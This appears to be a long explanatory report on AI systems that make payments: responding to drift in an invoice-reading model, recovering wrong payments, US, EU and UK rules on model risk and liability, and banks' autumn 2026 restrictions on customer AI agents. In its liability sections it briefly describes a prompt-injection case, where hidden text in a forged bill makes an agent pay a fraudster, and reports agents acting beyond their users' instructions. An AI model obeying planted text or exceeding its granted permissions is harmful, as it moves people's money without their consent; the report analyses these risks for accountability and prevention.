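When the chart raises an alarm at payment 960, the firm should first route new invoices to the clerks and hold the payments in the queue. Reviewing all 7,000 automatic invoices at three minutes each would take 350 hours a month, which is more than two full-time clerks can do. If the four recent errors all come from suppliers with the new layout, the firm can send only those suppliers' invoices to review and keep processing the rest automatically, while auditing more of the automatic ones.

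The firm next has to find the payments that have already gone wrong. The chart's score last rose from zero at audited payment 660, so the change probably happened around then. In the example, it happened 59 audited payments earlier, so the firm should search somewhat further back. In the month since payment 660, the firm has audited 300 payments and made about 7,000 automatic ones. At an error rate of 1%, about 70 of those 7,000 are wrong. If the suppliers with the new layout sent 1,000 of the invoices and the others still have an error rate of 0.2%, about 58 of the 70 errors are among those 1,000. Checking only these invoices costs $4,000, compared with $28,000 for all 7,000.

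This search requires good records. ChequeMark's developers suggest storing the model version with every prediction and keeping a register of when each version was in use. The firm also needs to record the threshold, rules and layout that applied to each payment. Without these records, it would have to check every payment.

About 14 of the 58 wrong payments will have settled within the past five banking days, and the firm can still try to reverse any of these that it sent by ACH in the wrong amount. It should do this before it finishes investigating the cause. For older payments, it can ask the supplier to return the money or agree to have it deducted from the next invoice. It should also look for underpayments and late payments, and pay what it owes with any late fees.

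A savings service or bank has to repay its customers. It should repay everyone the search identifies, including former customers, rather than wait for claims. The repayment should also cover resulting costs, such as a late fee on a failed rent payment.

Retraining the model is not always the right repair. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that what looks like drift may be corrupted data from another system. For example, if someone lowers the office scanner's resolution, clerks may misread blurred amounts and approve them. A model retrained on those approvals would learn the clerks' mistakes, so the firm should fix the scanner setting first. If a vendor's update caused the problem, the firm can return to the last version that passed the tests. If a credit model still ranks borrowers well but its probabilities are too low, recalibrating them may be enough.

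Retraining also takes time. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that the old model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready. If retraining and testing took three weeks, a 1% error rate on 7,000 payments a month would produce about 50 more wrong payments, unless clerks reviewed the affected invoices in the meantime.

If the firm finds no cause, it can audit another 300 payments at once. If none is wrong, the chart probably gave a false alarm, and the firm can reset it to zero. If the firm finds more errors, the payments stay in review until someone can explain the errors.

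Finally, the firm should record when the fault began, when the alarm went off, how many payments were wrong, how much money it recovered and what it changed. It should add the misread invoices to the fixed test set that it runs every night, so that it will notice if a later version makes the same error. The repaired version still has to pass a test on other invoices before it can make payments without review again.

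## Legal duties and liability for wrong payments

A firm that has paid the wrong amount can ask for the money back, but some payees refuse and others disappear. Who then bears the loss depends on the country, whether the payer is a consumer or a business, and how the system got access to the account. Even before anything goes wrong, US regulators expect banks to test their models, and European law often requires banks to let customers reach a person.

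### What US regulators expect of a bank's models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), emphasises that a bank's effort should match its risk, which depends partly on what the model is for and how much of the bank's business relies on it. For example, a fraud screen that handles a million payments a month needs more testing than a model that sorts the bank's post.

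Validation includes assessing conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For a system like OCBC's, a reviewer might ask why a familiar page layout should make a reading more trustworthy, and what happens when a forger copies that layout. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by comparing the amount it would have paid with the amount owed. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or data change. If it doesn't, the bank may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it.

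The regulators also describe "effective challenge", a critical review by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get changes made. An analyst who reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the release date may lack both independence and standing.

The Federal Reserve text applies the same principles to models bought from vendors, so a bank should learn how such a model works, validate it and keep checking its results, even though it may never see the code or the training data. It can do much of this by running its own labelled invoices through the model.

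The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner can therefore act if an untested model leads a bank to break the law.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they rely heavily on complex models. The guidance doesn't apply to the invoice firm, which isn't a bank. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Bank of America's fraud filter wrongly refused about 188,000 reports, but it would probably fall outside the definition if it was as simple as the CFPB's description suggests.

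### Guidance on generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers neither payment agents nor vision-language models that read invoices. It does cover a decision-tree program that scores the vision-language model's answers, because that program is an ordinary statistical model. A bank with a system like OCBC's would therefore have guidance for the scoring program only. For the vision-language model, the regulators say only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

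In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that the agencies would "in the near future" request information from the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* in June and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) on 9 July both described the request as still planned. The agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns how the FDIC examines banks' computer systems (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

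On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence". According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may look more closely at payment agents and at systems that release fraud holds. They may consider how serious a wrong action would be, whether the bank could reverse it, and how much the system can do without a person. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

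The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that, for riskier uses, the OCC's framework describes human approval of important decisions, records good enough to reconstruct what the system did, and ways to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that its language is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

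Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, how they can shut an agent down, and whether people remain involved in key decisions. A bank without answers may attract examiners' attention even though no AI-specific rule required it to have them.

### When European customers can ask for a person

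The US guidance is mainly about the bank's own risk, whereas European data-protection law gives rights to the person a decision affects. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

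A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under either exception, a bank can therefore automate a payment decision without anyone approving it in advance, as long as a person with the power to change it is available afterwards. Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every output without looking at the case, which the earlier evidence on human review suggests happens easily.

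In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. By the court's reasoning, a vendor that sells fraud scores may be making decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank freezes almost every account with a high score.

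In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which of her data the system had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her the formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

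In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most kinds of significant automated decision, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The company must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a company can't avoid the rules by having a person give token approval.

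The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, document and log the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assign competent people to that oversight and monitor how the system performs. EU lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from these duties.

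The table assumes that no person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

| Automated decision | Article 22 or the UK rules? | AI Act's credit-scoring duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a limited company's invoice | No, because they protect people and not companies | No |
| Wrongly holding a sole trader's invoice | Possibly, if the trader depends on the money | No |
| Moving a small sum into a customer's savings | Usually not, but possibly if it makes the customer miss the rent | No |
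| Holding one card payment for an hour | Probably not | No |
| Freezing a customer's account for weeks | Probably | No, because of the fraud exemption |
| Refusing a person a loan | Usually | Yes, from December 2027 |

These laws therefore cover few of the firm's 10,000 invoices. They matter much more to a bank that freezes accounts, but a right to human intervention doesn't limit the bank's error rate, and a customer may be unable to pay rent while waiting for an answer.

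### When a US customer gives an agent her password

Suppose a customer in the United States gives an AI agent the username and password for her bank account and asks it to pay her $120 electricity bill. The agent misreads the bill and sends $1,200 to the wrong company, which won't return it.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) explains that a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. This excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer has given the means of access, such as a password, until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the regulation's official commentary, the exclusion applies even when the person exceeds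 the authority given. If a customer lends her password to a nephew to pay a bill and he sends $1,200, more than the bill, she bears the loss.

It is less clear how this applies to software, because the exclusion refers to a "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation. The bank could argue that she gave her password to the company that runs the agent. If the agent runs on her own computer, the bank could argue that it is a tool and that she started the transfer herself. She would bear the loss under either argument. She could reply that an "incorrect" transfer also counts as an error, but the bank would answer that it carried out the instruction exactly as received. Her claim for a refund is weak, although courts have yet to settle the question. Hill (2026) reported in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial-services lawyers expect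 agents to test the limits of consumer law and lead to litigation.

Small changes to the facts can reverse the result.

| What happened | Who probably bears most of the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the bill | The customer |
| The agent paid after she had told the bank it no longer had her permission | The bank |
| A thief hacked the agent's provider, stole her password and used it | The bank |
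| A fraudster posing as an AI service tricked her into giving the password | The bank |
| Hidden text in a forged bill made her own agent pay a fraudster | Unclear |

The CFPB gives an example very close to the hacked provider. A consumer shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer, and a thief steals them from that company's computers and uses them to make a transfer. That transfer is unauthorized. So is a transfer made by a fraudster who tricked the customer into sharing a password, because the regulation doesn't count being tricked as giving access. If the customer reports a stolen password within two business days of learning of the theft, she normally loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 if she waits longer, and she can lose more if she doesn't report the transfers within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows them.

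In the forged bill case, the fraudster never obtained the password. The agent had it with the customer's permission and made the transfer itself, which favours the bank. But the customer can argue that the fraudster effectively took control of her access by deception, as a thief does by stealing a password. Prompt injection makes this a practical question that neither the regulation nor the CFPB's examples address.

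A customer's carelessness does not increase her liability. Under the regulation's commentary, a customer who wrote her PIN on the card keeps the same protection. When a customer reports an error, the bank must promptly carry out a reasonable investigation and may not wait for her to send more information. If the bank finds an error, it must correct the error within one business day.

The company that runs the agent may have duties too. Regulation E covers a company that gives a consumer a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it doesn't hold the account. An agent provider that issues its own payment credential might be covered and would then have to investigate errors itself. A provider that only enters the customer's bank password probably wouldn't be covered.

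### Why businesses have less protection

The firm can't use any of these consumer rules. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code cover its wires and, generally, its ACH credits to suppliers. Under those laws, the firm and its bank agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment order as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorized it.

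If a firm's agent has the login and device code and sends $50,000 for a $500 invoice, the bank has done what it agreed to do, so the firm has to recover the overpayment from the supplier. Even if a thief sent the order, the firm would usually bear the loss unless it could prove that the thief didn't get access through its staff, its systems or another source it controlled. That would be hard to prove if the thief stole the password from the firm's agent.

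The firm also shouldn't rely on the payee's name. If a payment order contains the box supplier's name but a fraudster's account number, the receiving bank may generally rely on the number alone, unless it knows that the two conflict.

A firm can strengthen its legal position by giving its bank written limits, such as a maximum of $1,000 for orders sent with the agent's credentials. If the bank accepts an unauthorized order that breaks these limits, it can't rely on the security procedure to charge the firm. The firm can't make this argument about a limit that exists only in the agent's prompt, because the bank has never seen it.

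### European rules on wrong payments

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after a theft, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to protect her login details. A record that someone used the right password doesn't necessarily prove that she authorized the payment.

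If the electricity customer lived in the EU, she would therefore have a better argument that she never consented to paying €1,200. But her bank could reply that giving her password to an unapproved service was an intentional breach, and a court would have to decide.

The dispute should arise less often in the EU because the customer must approve most online payments with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval covers a specific amount and payee. If her phone shows "€1,200" and she approves it without reading, she has authorized the payment. If the agent filled in the wrong account number and she approved that, the bank has also carried out the payment correctly under the law and only has to make reasonable efforts to help her recover the money.

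EU law also provides an alternative to sharing passwords with unapproved services. A licensed payment initiation service can start payments from a customer's bank account with her explicit consent, and the bank can't refuse access just because a third party is involved. If such a payment was unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer and then claims the money from the service if the service was at fault. An agent provider with this licence could therefore operate under existing rules, although it would have to meet their security requirements.

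The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with a £35 limit in place of €50. Since October 2024, UK banks must also reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities. It applies only to fraud, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake by an agent. If a fraudster deceives the agent and not the customer, it is uncertain whether the customer counts as a victim.

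In both the EU and the UK, larger businesses can agree with their banks to give up many of these protections, so the firm would have to read its contract there too.

### How banks responded in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for purchases by AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks want customers and merchants to keep choice and control over how they pay and get paid. They complained that nobody had clearly settled who is liable when things go wrong, and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved.

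The same month, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act for its users. Several large US banks then restricted outside agents within about a week in October. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup blocked agents that log in as the customer. Schwab's chief executive said the firm was stopping 10 to 20 attempts a week to move client money. Bank of America also limited agents' access, and Morgan Stanley reportedly blocked them.

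Most of these restrictions apply to moving money rather than viewing account information. Citi still allows limited read-only access through approved data-sharing services. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab is building connections that would let agents retrieve balances and do research, but not start transactions.

Wells Fargo changed its contract so that, from 24 November, it may treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Realtid's *Bankerna* adds that the customer is also responsible when the agent exceeds its instructions. The customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep evidence of this and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems,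 where the bank can't always see it.

The change extends an older rule about people appointed by the customer. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated an appointed person's transactions as authorized, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", except where the law prohibits it.

Other banks adopted similar terms or warnings in October and November. Under JPMorgan's new agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does. The National Law Review says the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that it took effect on 27 October 2026. Citi's update makes customers responsible for what outside agents do, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that this applies even if someone hacks the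 agent. Citi's terms do not place the same responsibility on customers who use the bank's own AI tools. PNC and Citizens followed with similar terms or warnings.

These terms can't take away rights that Congress has given consumers. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the warnings do not automatically override federal law, and according to the CFPB, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives the rights it grants. If a thief steals a customer's password from an agent's provider, a term that leaves her with the whole loss appears to conflict with the Act. If she has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers, Regulation E doesn't also require her to prove that she told the agent to stop. For an ordinary mistake by the agent, however, the terms mostly repeat what Regulation E probably says already.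 They have more effect on business customers, who don't have the Act's protection.

The banks that blocked AI agents from customer accounts were mostly acting on what agents might do. Axios reported in October that agents had contacted bank call centres and that some appeared to act beyond their users' instructions. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, the reports do not establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

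### Should a person approve every outgoing payment?

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorize money leaving an account. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that the bank is limiting agents' access while it develops procedures to establish who is liable for payments the agents authorize. The security argument is strong when agents use passwords, because an agent that logs in as the customer has all her permissions and leaves no separate record. The bank then can't tell whether she, her agent or a thief sent the order. Approving each payment would also create evidence of what she agreed to, as a signed mandate does for a purchase.

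Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle money from a checking account, which pays an average of 0.1%, to one that pays 3% or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The security argument may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check whether each restriction is needed for security. A rule against password sharing is easier to justify on those grounds than a refusal to build any safe way for agents to make payments.

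In a statement quoted by The Blaze (2026), the investor David Sacks argues that banks should support agents that customers direct, with permissions customers can grant, limit and revoke. He gives the connection between American Express and Muse as an example. He says most of the reported activity was customers sharing their passwords, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. He accepts read-only access as an interim step and says full access with a customer's password needs more caution. His position is therefore closer to the banks' than it appears in the public argument, since both oppose giving agents unlimited access for now.

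Views differ on whether the customer should have to approve each payment. Approval makes sense for a $5,000 transfer to a new payee, but a customer who receives ten requests a day will soon approve them without reading. A permission to pay one electricity company up to $150 a month would stop a $1,200 payment without sending the customer a request. It would also show the bank exactly what the customer had allowed.

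US regulators may influence whether banks have to offer such permissions. In 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with services that customers authorize, but a federal court stopped the agency from enforcing it. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Open questions include who counts as a customer's authorized representative and whether banks may charge for access. A requirement to share data would not require banks to let these services make payments.

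### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

One argument for protecting consumers is that someone who asks an agent to pay a bill can't inspect the model or predict how it will interpret the page. According to Realtid, Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told *Wired* that consumers approve goals, not every click. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what should happen if a customer can prove that she told an agent to stop but it carried on. Regulation E already protects careless consumers because banks can usually detect and prevent fraud better than consumers can, and the same reasoning could apply to agents.

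Banks can argue that they neither chose the agent nor saw its instructions. If they had to refund every mistake, they would have a strong reason to block all agents, including reliable ones. Customers might also take less care in choosing an agent. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, described the use of outside agents as "a liability transfer" that customers should understand.

Neither argument is a reason for the agent's provider to pay nothing. The provider chooses the model, tests it and decides which actions it can take, so the provider is often best placed to prevent the agent from misreading a bill. A sensible division of losses would make the provider pay when its agent exceeds a recorded permission, the bank pay when it ignores a limit it accepted, and the customer pay when the agent does what she allowed. This works only if someone keeps a record of the permission that all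 three can check. A customer could already sue the provider, but the provider's contract may limit what she can recover.

In an interview with Payments Dive, Serge Elkiner of the payment service Paze described a shopper who asks an agent for a navy blue T-shirt and receives a red one. Neither the bank nor the shop has a record of what the shopper asked for, so neither can tell whether the agent or the shop made the mistake.

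Escrow could help with disputes over purchases made by an AI agent. If an agent buys a $20 shirt, a neutral company would hold the money until the shopper confirms that the shirt is right, and return it if the shop takes back a wrong one. The shopper would not have to recover money from a seller who had already spent it. But escrow delays payment to honest sellers, and someone still has to decide who is right if the shop says it sent what the agent ordered. Escrow is also little use when the agent pays a real bill twice or sends money to a stranger's account outside the escrow system.

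Insurance could cover losses that escrow can't prevent, but it suits large, rare losses better than small, regular ones. The firm expects to lose about $2,800 a month on small automatic payments, or $33,600 a year. An insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its own costs, so the firm is better off bearing these losses itself. It has more reason to insure against a single $2 million payment to the wrong account, which it could not absorb.

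Existing insurance policies may not cover either. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in how standard policies cover generative AI. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but those lawsuits involve far more than wrong payments.

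Insurers also risk many claims at once, because one model serves many customers. Suppose an AI agent has a million users, each with a 0.1% chance per year of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year, or $1 per user. If the errors were independent, the total would vary little from year to year. But if a faulty update causes 5% of users to lose $1,000 in the same week, the insurer owes $50 million. The insurer would have to limit its total payout, charge much more than $1 per user, or require the provider to cap payments and release updates to a few users at a time.
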